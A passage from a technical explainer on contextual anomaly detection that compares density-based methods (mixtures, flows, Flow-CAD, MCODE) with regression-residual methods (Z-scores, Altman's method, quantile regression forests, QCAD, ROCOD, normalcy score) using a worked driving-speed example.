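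The 2% of reckless drivers also affect the scores. If the training data includes them, the density of 85 km/h on ice is 0.0005, the same as that of 65 km/h. Without them, the density of 85 km/h would be practically zero. The density of 70 km/h, which falls between the two groups, is only about 0.00026, so the model rates 70 km/h on ice as more unusual than 85 km/h. This is correct, since fewer cars on ice travel at 70 km/h than at 85 km/h, but it is a poor guide to danger. A flexible density model can learn a repeated fault as another kind of normal behaviour.

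The table is also limited because x has no further influence on y once the process has chosen a behaviour component. If spending rises steadily with income, the linked mixtures approximate the slope with a few steps, and expected spending stops rising after the last one. This may explain why, in Liang and Parthasarathy's example, the method gave its highest rank to a cardholder whose spending fitted an extreme income. The formula for p(y | x) does not penalise rare contexts, but a rich person's normal spending can still look improbable if the model groups that person with people who earn much less. A joint mixture with a sloping line inside each component would handle this case better, provided the line still holds at extreme incomes.

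### Neural conditional models

A mixture density network keeps the weighted sum of normal distributions but uses a neural network to calculate the weights, means and spreads from x. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log p(y | x) over the records. Unlike the objective for a joint mixture, this one contains no p(x), so modelling the distribution of contexts does not improve it. All contexts share the same network, so records from wet roads can improve the estimates for icy ones. However, the network is flexible enough to shrink one component to a narrow spike around a single training record, and that record's density can then grow without limit even though the model has learned nothing useful.

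A conditional normalising flow does not require a choice of components. It learns a reversible transformation, which depends on x, between the behaviour y and a standard normal variable z. The simplest example subtracts the mean for the road and divides by the standard deviation: z = (y − μ(x)) / σ(x). For 60 km/h on ice, z is 2.5. The density of the speed is the density of z multiplied by the factor by which the transformation scales distances. Here that is 0.0175 × 1/8, or 0.0022 per km/h. Practical flows chain many reversible steps and can represent skewed distributions or ones with several peaks.

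Conditional autoencoders usually score a case by their error in reconstructing y rather than by a density. Some versions, including the conditional Wasserstein autoencoder, also push the compressed codes towards a chosen distribution.

Behaviour can also be a category with a huge number of values, such as the function a program calls or the account that logs in. Calculating a probability for each value would then be slow, because the probabilities have to add up to one. *Cadence: Conditional Anomaly Detection for Events Using Noise Contrastive Estimation* avoids this by turning density estimation into classification. In noise contrastive estimation, a network learns to distinguish real events from artificial ones drawn from a known distribution q(y). With equal numbers of each, the ideal odds that an event is real are p(y | x) / q(y), so multiplying the odds by q(y) recovers the conditional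 probability.

### Flow-CAD

*Flow-CAD* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single neural network for all contexts but does not calculate a density when scoring a case. It uses flow matching, which trains a flow by teaching a network the direction in which to move from noise to data.

For each record, training draws a random noise value z from a standard normal distribution and a random time t between 0 and 1. A straight path leads from the noise to the observed behaviour:

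yₜ = (1 − t) z + t y.

At t = 0 the point on the path is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is y. The velocity along the path is constant and equals y − z. A network f receives the current point, the context and the time, and must predict this velocity. Its training loss is the average of

‖f(yₜ, x, t) − (y − z)‖²

over records, noise and times. Many pairs of noise and behaviour pass through the same point, and the network does not receive y or z separately. The best it can do is predict the average velocity of all the paths that go through that point in that context.

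The driving log shows how this exposes an anomaly. Suppose the speeds are rescaled so that the noise has a mean of 89 km/h and a standard deviation of 16.5 km/h, matching the log as a whole, and a car doing 85 km/h is paired with a noise value of 89 km/h. Halfway along the path, the point is at 87 km/h and the true velocity is −4 km/h per unit of time. If the road is dry, a perfectly trained network predicts that the path will end at about 88 km/h, so its predicted velocity is wrong by only 5 km/h per unit of time. If the road is icy, it predicts that the path will end at about 49 km/h. With half a unit of time left, that makes the predicted velocity −77 km/h per unit of time and the error 73.

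The residual is the size of this error, calculated separately for each behaviour feature. Flow-CAD divides it by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the recorded values from their own median. The MAD of speed in the log is about 10 km/h, so the scaled residual is about 0.5 on the dry road and 7 on ice. Without this scaling, a feature with large numerical values could outweigh the others. The method then caps each scaled residual at 10, because one very large error could otherwise determine the whole score. The score is the sum of the capped residuals.

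One noise value and one time could give an unrepresentative result, so Flow-CAD repeats the calculation for 16 noise values with 16 times each and averages the 256 scores. Li and colleagues show that the variance of this average is

σ_z² / 16 + σ_t² / 256,

where σ_z² is the variation between paths and σ_t² the variation along a path. Drawing more noise values therefore helps more than drawing more times, since it reduces both terms. Raising the number of noise values from 2 to 16 improved detection on all 20 of their benchmark datasets, and going on to 128 added little. Their general guarantee is much weaker. To ensure that the randomness cannot reverse any ranking among 20,000 cases, it requires a gap between two scores that exceeds the entire range of the score.

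Li and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding likelihoods. First, computing log p(y | x) from the trained network takes a lot of computation, because it means following the network's velocities backwards from y to the noise in many small steps and adding up how much they stretch or compress space. Second, they cite earlier research in which likelihood was an unreliable sign of anomalies in complex data. The amount of computation is a sound reason for using residuals in large tables. The evidence on reliability is harder to apply here, because a residual can have some of the same faults. Li and colleagues themselves prove that, for a single feature with a normal distribution, their score ranks cases in the same order as the likelihood.

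Flow-CAD trains on the same unlabelled table that it scores, so its training data include the anomalies. Like the linked mixtures, the network could therefore learn the habits of the reckless 2% of drivers on ice.

### Density height and tail probability

Likelihood is also a flawed score for every estimator of p(y | x), because density heights are not comparable across contexts with different spreads. The next table shows this for the second driving log.

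| Car | Deviations from the road's mean | Density per km/h | Tail probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 km/h, dry | 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.32 |
| 52 km/h, icy | 1.5 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 34 km/h, flooded | 1.8 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

The tail probability is the chance that a car on the same road is at least as far from the average speed, in either direction. It is about one in three for the first car, on the dry road, and about one in 14 for the last, on the flooded road. The two cars still have equal densities because the area under every density curve is 1, so a narrow curve has to be taller than a wide one. This is also why a car at exactly the average speed had a rarity of 3.6 on a dry road but only 2.5 in a flood.

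Suppose the manager flags every car whose conditional density is at or below that of a car going 60 km/h on ice. When all cars are behaving normally, this rule flags 2.6% of them on dry roads, 1.2% on ice and 0.7% in floods. The share is highest on dry roads only because speeds vary most there. A rule based on tail probability flags the same share of normal cars on every road if the model is accurate.

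Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If we recorded the logarithm of speed, each density would be multiplied by the speed. The equal densities for the cars at 105 km/h on a dry road and 52 km/h on ice would become 1.69 and 0.84. The share of cars faster than a given car is the same on either scale.

Tail probability, too, can fail when a distribution has two peaks. If lorries on a dry road do about 60 km/h and cars about 110 km/h, a vehicle at 85 km/h may be rare without being in either tail. An alternative is to calculate the chance that a random case from the same context has a lower density than the observed one. This detects values in the gap between the peaks and also works with several behaviour features, although a change of scale can still affect it. For the drivers on ice, though, it would still rank 70 km/h as stranger than 85 km/h, an awkward result that the ordinary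 upper tail avoids by ranking the faster car as more extreme. The choice depends on whether the analyst wants to find rare speeds or high ones.

Flow-CAD does not escape the problem of unequal spreads. Li and colleagues calculate the average squared residual, before scaling and clipping, for a feature with a standard normal distribution. For a value k standard deviations from the mean, the result is (π/4)(1 + k²). Repeating the calculation for a standard deviation of s gives

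(π/4) s (1 + k²),

so a context with more varied behaviour produces higher scores. By this formula, 60 km/h on ice scores the same as about 115 km/h on a dry road, although their tail probabilities are 0.012 and 0.09. The actual score uses absolute residuals instead of squares. Before clipping, these also increase with s, though less steeply. Dividing by the MAD does not correct this, because Flow-CAD calculates one MAD for each behaviour feature over the whole table rather than one for each context. The manager could instead compare each score with those of cars in similar contexts, if there are enough of them.

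### Judging several behaviour features together

Suppose the log also records the distance to the car in front. On dry roads, this gap averages 50 m with a standard deviation of 20 m, and its correlation with speed is 0.8, since faster drivers usually leave more room. A car doing 112.5 km/h is 1.5 standard deviations faster than average, and a 20 m gap is 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average. Each has a tail probability of 0.13, so testing them separately would flag neither. But drivers at that speed leave an average of 74 m, with a standard deviation of 12 m. The gap is therefore 4.5 standard deviations too short for the speed, and a deviation that large should occur in about one in 150,000 cars.

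In *MCODE*, Hong and Hauskrecht address this problem for yes/no behaviour features, such as the labels on an image or the diagnoses of a patient. The number of combinations doubles with every label, so one of their datasets, of video clips with 101 labels, has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible answers for each clip. No one could estimate a separate probability for each of these. MCODE fits one model per label instead and estimates

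ρᵢ = p(yᵢ | x, all the other labels).

Each model is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict the probability of a yes/no outcome. For the video clips, which have 120 context features, the models require about 22,000 parameters in total. A label can look wrong because it doesn't fit either the image or the other labels.

Multiplying the probabilities gives only an approximate value for p(y | x), because every label helps to predict every other, so the product counts each relationship between two labels twice. An exact calculation would multiply the probability of the first label given x alone, the probability of the second given x and the first, and so on.

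Hong and Hauskrecht prefer to keep the probabilities separate, partly because small errors accumulate in a product. Suppose a clip has 100 labels and the model gives each a probability of 0.94. The product is 0.002. In another clip, 99 labels have a probability of 0.99 and one clearly wrong label has a probability of 0.01. The product is 0.0037, so the clip with the wrong label is scored as more normal than the clip whose labels are all fairly probable. A score based only on the least probable label ranks the two clips correctly.

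MCODE offers five scores. One multiplies the label probabilities, another takes the lowest, and the other three apply ordinary anomaly detectors to the list of probabilities. The best choice depends on the kind of fault. A careless image tagger may get one label wrong, but a network attack can disturb many features slightly, and a score based only on the worst feature would ignore much of that evidence.

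Hong and Hauskrecht also argue that the mixtures of Song and colleagues can only be used to judge all the behaviour features at once, because obtaining p(yᵢ | x) for a single feature would take too much computation. This seems mistaken, because the marginal densities of a normal distribution have simple formulas. An analyst can drop the other behaviour features from each component and keep the table unchanged. Their other objections, that EM is slow on large datasets and that normal distributions may not suit the data, are stronger.

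Flow-CAD applies the joint approach to numerical behaviour. Its network receives all the behaviour features at the current point on the path, so the predicted change in speed can depend on the gap. The score is still a sum with one term per feature, and Li and colleagues use these terms to suggest where an analyst should look first. In a dataset on building energy efficiency, the two behaviour features contributed about 4.1 and 2.4 to the score of an anomalous record, compared with 0.4 or less each for a normal record in a similar context. The larger term does not prove which value is wrong. In the driving example, the mismatch can be described equally well as too short a gap or too high a speed.

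## How do regression-residual methods work?

A regression model predicts the average behaviour in each context instead of estimating the full distribution p(y | x). The analyst then judges each case by its residual, the difference between the observed behaviour and the prediction. For icy roads in the second driving log, the model predicts 40 km/h, so a car doing 60 km/h has a residual of 20 km/h.

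Whether 20 km/h is a lot depends on how much speeds usually vary. Dividing the residual by a typical spread gives a Z-score:

Z(x, y) = (y − f(x)) / S,

where f(x) is the prediction and S is the standard deviation of the residuals in the training data. Doctors use Z-scores to judge measurements such as the width of the aorta. According to Bindini and colleagues, f is often a straight line, and a Z-score above 2 is a typical threshold for an anomaly.

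A contextual method predicts behaviour from context, never the reverse. Li and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection using Quantile Regression Forests*, compare this with dependency-based detection, which predicts every feature from the others and adds up the errors. In the driving log, a dependency-based detector would also predict the road from the speed. The careful driver in the flood would then get a higher score, because at 25 km/h the road is more likely to be icy than flooded.

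### When a Z-score matches a density test

Suppose that behaviour in every context follows a normal distribution around f(x), always with the same standard deviation S. The conditional density then satisfies

−log p(y | x) = Z² / 2 + log(S√(2π)).

The last term is the same for every case, so ranking cases by the size of Z gives the same order as ranking them by conditional density. The tail probability also depends only on Z. Under these conditions, the analyst needs only a regression and a single spread, not a full density estimate.

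If the spread varies with the context, σ(x) replaces S in this formula, and the last term is larger where behaviour varies more. If the analyst divides each residual by the correct σ(x), ranking cases by Z-score still gives the same order as ranking them by tail probability, but no longer the same order as ranking them by density.

### The failure of a single spread

In the driving log, the standard deviation of all the residuals together is about 14.9 km/h. This is almost exactly the standard deviation for dry roads alone, because nearly 98% of the records come from dry roads. With S = 14.9, the car doing 60 km/h on ice has a Z-score of only 1.3 and is not flagged. With the icy-road standard deviation of 8 km/h, its Z-score is 2.5, which reaches the cut-off.

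| Road | Actual spread | Speed at which Z = 2.5, using S = 14.9 | Speed at which Z = 2.5, using the road's own spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 15 km/h | 127 km/h | 127.5 km/h |
| Icy | 8 km/h | 77 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Flooded | 5 km/h | 62 km/h | 37.5 km/h |

Using a single spread makes hardly any difference on dry roads, but it lets drivers on ice go 17 km/h faster before anyone checks them. Bindini and colleagues describe the opposite error, writing that a single S overestimates Z where variability is low. This appears to be a slip, since dividing by too large a spread makes the score smaller.

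One remedy is to divide the data into groups and calculate a spread for each. This works for dry and icy roads, but continuous contexts such as age have no natural groups. MedCalc's *Age-Related Reference Interval*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, lists three problems with age groups. Each group needs at least 120 people for the usual confidence intervals, someone has to choose the boundaries, and the limits jump at each boundary. If a boundary falls at 40, the same test result could be classed as normal at 39 and abnormal at 40.

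### Altman's second regression

Altman (1993), in *Construction of age-related reference centiles using absolute residuals*, proposed a way to model spread that changes smoothly with age. The analyst first fits the mean as a function of age and calculates each person's residual. A second regression then predicts the residual's absolute value from age. Where measurements vary more, the residuals are larger on average, so the second curve is higher there.

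The average absolute residual is smaller than the standard deviation. If residuals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their absolute values follow a half-normal distribution, whose mean is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Multiplying by √(π/2), about 1.25, therefore recovers σ. On icy roads, the average absolute residual is 6.4 km/h, which gives a spread of 8 km/h. On dry roads it is 12 km/h, which gives 15. The Z-score becomes

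Z(x, y) = (y − f(x)) / σ̂(x),

where σ̂(x) is the spread that the second regression predicts. Altman illustrates the method with 450 measurements of the length of fetuses' feet.

The analyst can check the result by plotting the Z-scores against the context. Their standard deviation should be close to 1 everywhere, but with the single S it would be only 0.54 for icy roads. MedCalc recommends starting with the simplest plausible curves and adding terms only if the Z-scores still show a pattern, because a curve with many terms may fit the sample well but be unreliable for new cases. A straight line for the spread can also fall below zero at the edge of the data. Bindini and colleagues' normalcy score avoids this by modelling the logarithm of the spread.

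Sometimes a change of scale makes the second regression unnecessary. If the spread is proportional to the mean, taking logarithms makes the spread roughly constant. The driving log nearly meets this condition, because the standard deviation is 17% of the mean on dry roads and 20% on ice and in floods. With logarithms of speed and a single S, 60 km/h on ice scores about 2.5, almost the same as with the icy-road spread. But 20 km/h on ice, which is just as far below the average, scores about −3.9, because logarithms stretch the low end of the scale and the recorded speeds were already symmetrical.

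Growth charts often have the opposite problem, since body weight is skewed, with a longer tail of heavy children than of light ones. *The LMS method for constructing normalized growth standards* chooses a power transformation for each age that removes the skewness. It summarises the data in three smooth curves, for the power L, the average M and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a fraction of the average. Writing V for this fraction, the score is

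Z = ((y / M)^L − 1) / (L V).

When L is 1, this reduces to the ordinary Z-score. As L approaches 0, it becomes log(y / M) / V, the version for logarithms. The method can correct for a long tail and a changing spread together, but it still assumes that children of each age vary around a single central value.

### When nobody drives at the average speed

On a city street with traffic lights, suppose half the cars are stopped or barely moving and the other half are doing about 50 km/h. The mean and standard deviation are both about 25 km/h. A car doing 25 km/h therefore has a Z-score of about 0, the most normal possible, although no other car is moving at that speed. The other cars score about −1 or 1.

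A least-squares regression estimates the mean, which may be a rare or even impossible value. Altman's second regression does not fix this, because the problem is in f(x) rather than in the spread. Li and van Leeuwen make this objection to earlier contextual methods, including ROCOD, which compares behaviour with averages estimated from similar cases and from a regression on all the data. They propose conditional quantiles, which can describe the shape of the whole distribution.

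The α-quantile for a context is the smallest value such that at least a share α of the cases in that context are at or below it. On icy roads, the 0.9-quantile is about 50 km/h, because 90% of cars there travel at that speed or slower. The 0.5-quantile is the median, and a percentile is a quantile expressed in hundredths.

Ordinary quantile regression finds these values by penalising underestimates and overestimates at different rates. For the 0.9-quantile, each km/h of underestimate adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each km/h of overestimate adds 0.1. Raising the prediction reduces the total penalty until 90% of the records lie below it. The analyst has to fit a separate curve for each quantile to describe the whole distribution.

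### Quantile regression forests

*Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006) obtains all the quantiles from one model, which builds on the random forest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree divides the records using a series of questions about the context, such as whether the road is icy and then whether the temperature is below −3°C. The final groups of records are called leaves. The trees differ because each is trained on a random resample of the records, and each question is chosen using only a random selection of features.

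To predict the speed in a new context, an ordinary random forest finds the matching leaf in each tree and averages the mean speeds of those leaves. A quantile regression forest keeps every speed in each leaf. If a tree's matching leaf contains four records, each gets a weight of 1/4 and all other records get zero. The forest then averages the weights over its trees.

The next table shows the calculation for an imaginary forest of two trees, whose matching leaves contain four and five records.

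| Speed | Weight in tree 1 | Weight in tree 2 | Average weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 35 km/h | 0 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| 38 km/h | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.450 |
| 42 km/h | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| 45 km/h | 0 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.775 |
| 50 km/h | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.900 |
| 60 km/h | 0 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The running total estimates the probability of travelling at a given speed or slower. It first reaches 0.5 at 42 km/h, so this is the median, and it reaches 0.9 at 50 km/h. In symbols,

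F̂(y | x) = Σ wᵢ(x), summed over all records i with yᵢ ≤ y,

where wᵢ(x) is the average weight of record i.

Like the kernel estimator, this gives similar contexts more weight, but the forest learns from the data which contexts to treat as similar. If a car's colour has no effect on its speed, splitting on colour will rarely improve the trees' predictions much, so cars of different colours can share a leaf. Meinshausen reports that the method seems to cope well with many irrelevant features, though the theoretical analysis does not explain why.

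The estimated distribution provably approaches the true one as the number of records grows, under certain conditions. One is that the true distribution has no gaps, which excludes the street where nobody drives at 25 km/h. The forest can still describe such a street, but the proof does not cover that case.

Meinshausen suggests detecting anomalies by their distance from the conditional median, divided by a robust measure of spread such as the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). This adapts to the narrower spread on ice but still fails with the two groups of cars. If 60% of cars on the street are standing still and the rest are doing 50 km/h, the median is 0 and the interquartile range is 50 km/h. The car doing 25 km/h then scores 0.5, which is lower than the score of 1 for ordinary cars doing 50 km/h.

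### How QCAD turns quantiles into a score

Li and van Leeuwen's method, QCAD (quantile-based contextual anomaly detection), uses the distance between neighbouring percentiles instead. Since 1% of cases fall between one percentile and the next, the density in that interval is approximately 0.01 divided by its width. A wide interval therefore has a low density, which indicates unusual behaviour.

For each case, QCAD first selects a reference group of cases with similar contexts. It compares contexts using Gower's distance, which can combine numbers and categories by averaging the differences across features. For road type, the difference is 0 if the types match and 1 if they don't. For temperature, it is the difference in degrees divided by the full range. If these are the only two features and temperatures range over 40°C, two icy roads that differ by 5°C are 0.06 apart, while an icy and a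 dry road at the same temperature are 0.5 apart.

The reference group normally contains 500 cases, or half the data if that is fewer. The driving log has only 200 icy records, so at least 300 of the neighbours of a car on ice must come from other roads. The estimate can still be accurate, because QCAD then trains a quantile regression forest on the group, and its trees can separate icy roads from the others.

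The score for a behaviour feature is the width of the percentile interval that contains the observed value. QCAD first rescales each behaviour feature so that it runs from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset, which makes the widths of different features comparable. A value faster than every record to which the forest gives any weight lies beyond the 100th percentile, so no interval contains it. Its score is then

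(1 + (y − τ₁₀₀) / (τ₇₅ − τ₂₅)) × the widest interval,

where τ₁₀₀ is the 100th percentile and τ₇₅ − τ₂₅ is the interquartile range. The same rule applies in reverse below the lowest percentile. The score therefore keeps rising as the value moves further from the data, until it reaches a cap of 0.1.

Suppose speeds in the log range from 0 to 150 km/h, and the forests recover the correct speed distributions for icy and dry roads. Suppose also that the fastest neighbours are travelling at 62 km/h on ice and 136 km/h on a dry road.

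| Car | Position of the speed | Width, extended if necessary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, icy | 50th to 51st percentile | 0.2 km/h | 0.001 |
| 60 km/h, icy | 99th to 100th percentile | 3.4 km/h | 0.023 |
| 85 km/h, icy | Beyond the 100th percentile | 10.6 km/h | 0.071 |
| 100 km/h, icy | Beyond the 100th percentile | 15.4 km/h | 0.1 (cap) |
| 127.5 km/h, dry | 99th to 100th percentile | 11.1 km/h | 0.074 |

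On the city street, the 50th percentile of speed might be 2 km/h and the 51st percentile 48 km/h. A car travelling at 25 km/h falls in this 46 km/h wide interval and gets the maximum score. QCAD detects this anomaly, which the Z-score misses completely.

In the last row of the driving table, the car on the dry road scores slightly higher than the car doing 85 km/h on ice, even though it is 2.5 standard deviations above average and the car on ice is 5.6 above. This happens because interval width is the inverse of density and, like density, is not comparable across contexts with different spreads. Dividing each width by the interquartile range for its own road would give about 0.55 for the dry road and 0.98 for ice, which puts the two cars in a more sensible order.

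### Adding and explaining the scores

QCAD trains a separate forest for each behaviour feature and averages the scores. The cap has the same purpose as the one in Flow-CAD. For instance, five scores of 0.03 have a higher average than one score of 0.1 and four near zero.

Unlike Flow-CAD, separate forests cannot detect an unusual combination of normal values, such as a fairly high speed with a fairly short gap. The analyst could add speed to the context when judging the gap, but would have to suspect the relationship in advance.

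Adding the scores lets the analyst see which feature contributed most. Li and van Leeuwen demonstrate this with 532 footballers in the English Premier League in 2020–21. The context is each player's positions, age, matches, starts and minutes played, and the behaviour is goals and assists. QCAD ranked Matheus Pereira, with 11 goals and 6 assists, among the ten most anomalous players. Detectors that ignored the context treated him as normal because his totals were not unusual for the league.

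Most players in Pereira's reference group were midfielders or forwards aged 22 to 28 who had played more than 25 matches. His goals contributed most to his anomaly score, and his assists were only slightly higher than expected. Patrick Bamford had more of both, with 17 goals and 7 assists, but QCAD classified him as normal for his context. The example also shows that an anomaly need not be a fault, since a scout would look for players like Pereira.

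For each flagged feature, QCAD plots the estimated distribution and marks the observed value on it, so a coach can see how far the player is from comparable players without studying the forest. The explanation shows which feature deviates but not why. Pereira might have been a better finisher than the others, or he might have taken more penalties, which the context does not include.

QCAD takes a lot of computation because it trains a new forest for every case and every behaviour feature. For 10,000 driving records with two behaviour features, speed and following distance, it trains 20,000 forests. A single forest trained on all the records would already give each context its own weights, so the separate reference groups do not seem essential for estimating quantiles. They are useful mainly for explanation, since they give the analyst a list of comparable cases.

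### Anomalies in the training data

The examples so far have assumed that the training data show normal behaviour. Li and van Leeuwen say that most anomaly detection methods make this assumption, but an analyst searching for unknown anomalies usually has only the data that contain them. The anomalies then affect both the prediction and the spread that the analyst uses to judge them.

Suppose that 20 of the 200 cars on ice are doing 85 km/h. They raise the average from 40 to 44.5 km/h and the standard deviation from 8 to about 15.5 km/h. The Z-score of a car doing 85 km/h therefore falls from 5.6 to 2.6, and that of a car doing 60 km/h from 2.5 to 1.0, an effect statisticians call masking.

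There is a limit to how high the reckless drivers can score, however fast they go. If a share ε of the records in a context all have the same extreme value, their Z-score cannot exceed

√((1 − ε) / ε).

For a group that makes up 10% of the records, the limit is 3. Above about 14%, the limit falls below the cut-off of 2.5, so the group cannot reach the cut-off at any speed. In the flood, a single car is one of five records, or 20%, so its limit is 2. Even at 200 km/h it would not reach the cut-off, because its own speed would increase the spread so much.

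A few anomalies can also tilt a fitted line, especially if their contexts are unusual. For example, suppose five cars are driving in different amounts of rain. Among the first four, speed falls by 5 km/h for each extra millimetre of rain per hour. The fifth does 90 km/h in very heavy rain, where the same trend would predict 40 km/h.

| Rain | Speed | Residual, fitting all five cars | Residual, fitting the other four |
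|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm/h | 90 km/h | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 1 mm/h | 85 km/h | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 mm/h | 80 km/h | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 mm/h | 75 km/h | −8.9 | −11.2 |
| 10 mm/h | 90 km/h | 3.2 | 50.0 |

The car in the heaviest rain has a rainfall value so far from the others that it pulls the least-squares line close to its own speed. Its residual is therefore only 3.2 km/h, and the car in 3 mm of rain appears the most unusual. If the analyst instead predicts each car's speed from the other four, the residual of the car in the heaviest rain rises to 50 km/h, far above the rest. The normal cars' residuals are still distorted, because that car remains in the data used to predict their speeds.

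Cross-validation does this by dividing the data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others. Bindini and colleagues use five parts, so no case is scored by a model trained on it. But they insert the artificial anomalies before dividing the data, so each model still trains on anomalies from the other parts. Held-out fitting prevents a lone anomaly from lowering its own score, but anomalies in a group can still lower each other's scores. In the icy example, about 16 of the 160 training records would come from reckless drivers, the same 10% as before, and the reckless drivers' Z-scores would hardly change.

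Robust methods reduce the influence of extreme values instead. For the 200 cars on ice, the manager could replace the mean with the median, 41 km/h, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median absolute deviation, about 9.2 km/h. The factor of 1.48 makes this measure equal to the standard deviation for a normal distribution. The cars doing 85 km/h then score 4.8 instead of 2.6. The car doing 60 km/h scores 2.1, up from 1.0 but still below the cut-off.

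Fitting the median doesn't always prevent an anomaly from bending the line. In the rain example, the line with the smallest total absolute error passes exactly through the anomalous car, so the car's residual is zero. A trimmed fit uses the line that best fits any four of the five cars. This recovers the original trend, but the analyst has to decide in advance how many records to disregard.

QCAD responds to contamination differently. If the 20 reckless drivers travel at slightly different speeds between 83 and 87 km/h, they fill the top ten percentile intervals, each about 0.4 km/h wide, and score about 0.003, close to normal. A car doing 60 km/h falls in the wide gap below them and gets the maximum score. This is similar to Song and colleagues' mixtures, in which a repeated fault is modelled as another kind of normal driving.

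MathWorks' *Detect Outliers Using Quantile Regression*, a software example, advises analysts to decide whether to remove outliers or use a robust analysis. Removing them and refitting the model is simple, but it changes the fit even when the data are clean. If the manager deletes every dry-road record more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, the estimated spread shrinks from 15 to about 14.3 km/h even if all the drivers were behaving normally. The same cut-off would then flag about 1.7% of normal cars instead of 1.2%.

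A reference sample of cases known to be normal avoids these compromises. In their study of the aorta, Bindini and colleagues train the model on normal subjects and use it to assess patients with a malformed heart valve. Their dataset has 1,110 normal subjects. A fleet manager could do the same by recording careful drivers on each kind of road, although a few weeks of supervised driving might not include rare conditions such as a flood.

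## Can the score be trusted when few examples share the context?

The average of 25 km/h and standard deviation of 5 km/h used so far for flooded roads come from only five records in the second driving log. If speeds in floods follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 14 km/h.

A car doing 40 km/h in a flood is 3 standard deviations above the average, which would be a one-in-370 case under a normal distribution. Student's t distribution, which allows for errors in the estimated average and spread, gives a chance of about one in 19. On ice, where there are 200 records, the same correction only changes one in 370 to about one in 320.

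With so few flood records, an estimator has to borrow from other contexts or extend a trend from them. Borrowing fails if people drive differently in floods than on ice, and extending a trend fails if the trend doesn't continue. Either way, the score depends mostly on an assumption about floods.

### ROCOD's neighbours and regression

Liang and Parthasarathy designed ROCOD for sparse contexts. In their credit-card example, five cardholders have incomes that few others share, and three of them spend amounts that do not fit their income. A method that compares cardholders only with others on similar incomes has almost nobody to compare these five with.

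ROCOD therefore makes two predictions for each case. The local prediction, Φ, is the average behaviour of the case's contextual neighbours, the cases whose context features are similar enough to its own. The global prediction, Ψ, comes from a regression trained on the whole dataset. ROCOD combines them as

ŷᵢ = λᵢ Φ(xᵢ) + (1 − λᵢ) Ψ(xᵢ), with λᵢ = √nᵢ / √n_max,

where nᵢ is the number of neighbours of case i and n_max is the largest number that any case has. The anomaly score is the distance between the observed behaviour and ŷᵢ. If there are several behaviour features, those that the method predicts well across the dataset count for more, because a small deviation in a predictable feature is stronger evidence.

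Liang and Parthasarathy reason that an average over many neighbours captures local detail, while an average over a few is noisy. A regression is steadier but may miss that detail. In their tests, combining the neighbour average with a tree-based regression beat either method alone on five of six datasets and tied with the regression on the sixth.

The next table shows the weights for the driving log if a car's neighbours are the other cars on the same kind of road.

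| Road | Neighbours | Weight on neighbours | Weight on regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,794 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Icy | 199 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Flooded | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The average of 199 icy neighbours is accurate to about 0.6 km/h, yet it gets only 14% of the weight, because λ depends on the number of neighbours relative to the number in the most crowded context, not on how accurate the local average is. Liang and Parthasarathy take the square root to bring the weighted term closer to a normal distribution. They did not derive it from the size of the error.

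The expected speed in a flood then depends almost entirely on the regression. Suppose this is a straight line that predicts speed from the road's grip, and that grip is 0.8 on dry roads, 0.2 on ice and 0.5 in floods. The line passes close to the average speeds for dry roads and ice, so it predicts about 65 km/h for a flood, where grip is halfway between the two. After adding the small contribution from the neighbours, ROCOD expects about 64 km/h. A careful driver doing 25 km/h in the flood is 39 km/h below this, a larger deviation than that of the car doing 60 km/h on ice. A driver doing 65 km/h in the flood is only about 1 km/h above it, and so looks almost normal.

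If a case has no neighbours at all, λ is zero and ROCOD relies entirely on the regression. Liang and Parthasarathy present this as the solution to empty contexts. It does produce a score, but the analyst cannot tell from the score that it came from extrapolation. The score also depends on the type of regression. A straight line keeps rising beyond the highest income in the data, while a regression tree repeats the average of its last group. For a new cardholder with a much higher income, the two could predict very different levels of normal spending.

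ROCOD finds neighbours using cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. With a single positive feature such as income, every pair of cardholders has a similarity of exactly 1, so they all count as each other's neighbours. The credit-card example would need another measure of similarity, which the method allows.

Liang and Parthasarathy examined sparse contexts in a dataset of network connections, some of which were attacks. They plotted the 100 connections with the sparsest contexts and compared them with the 100 that each of three detectors ranked as most suspicious. Song and colleagues' method and a distance-based detector both flagged groups of normal connections, most of which had sparse contexts. ROCOD did not flag these. This suggests that ROCOD raises fewer false alarms in sparse contexts, but it doesn't show whether ROCOD finds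 the attacks that occur there.

ROCOD also does not account for spread, so a deviation of 20 km/h counts equally on every road. In the simulation of girls' heights, Bindini and colleagues found that ROCOD scored heights poorly because their spread changes with age.

### The normalcy score

Bindini and colleagues' method, the normalcy score, includes an estimate of how uncertain each score is. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the natural variation in behaviour within a context, such as the range of speeds people choose on ice. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few examples, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

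The method uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. The analyst starts with a distribution that covers a wide range of curves, called the prior. Each record then makes the curves that pass far from it less probable. The curves that are still probable lie close together where there are many records and spread out where there are few. Far from any data, the distribution returns to the prior.

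One Gaussian process, f₁, models the mean behaviour in each context, and another, f₂, models the logarithm of the spread. The normalcy score is

NS(x, y) = (y − f₁(x)) / exp(f₂(x)).

This looks like a Z-score, but f₁ and f₂ are uncertain, so NS has a probability distribution even for a single car. Its expected value is

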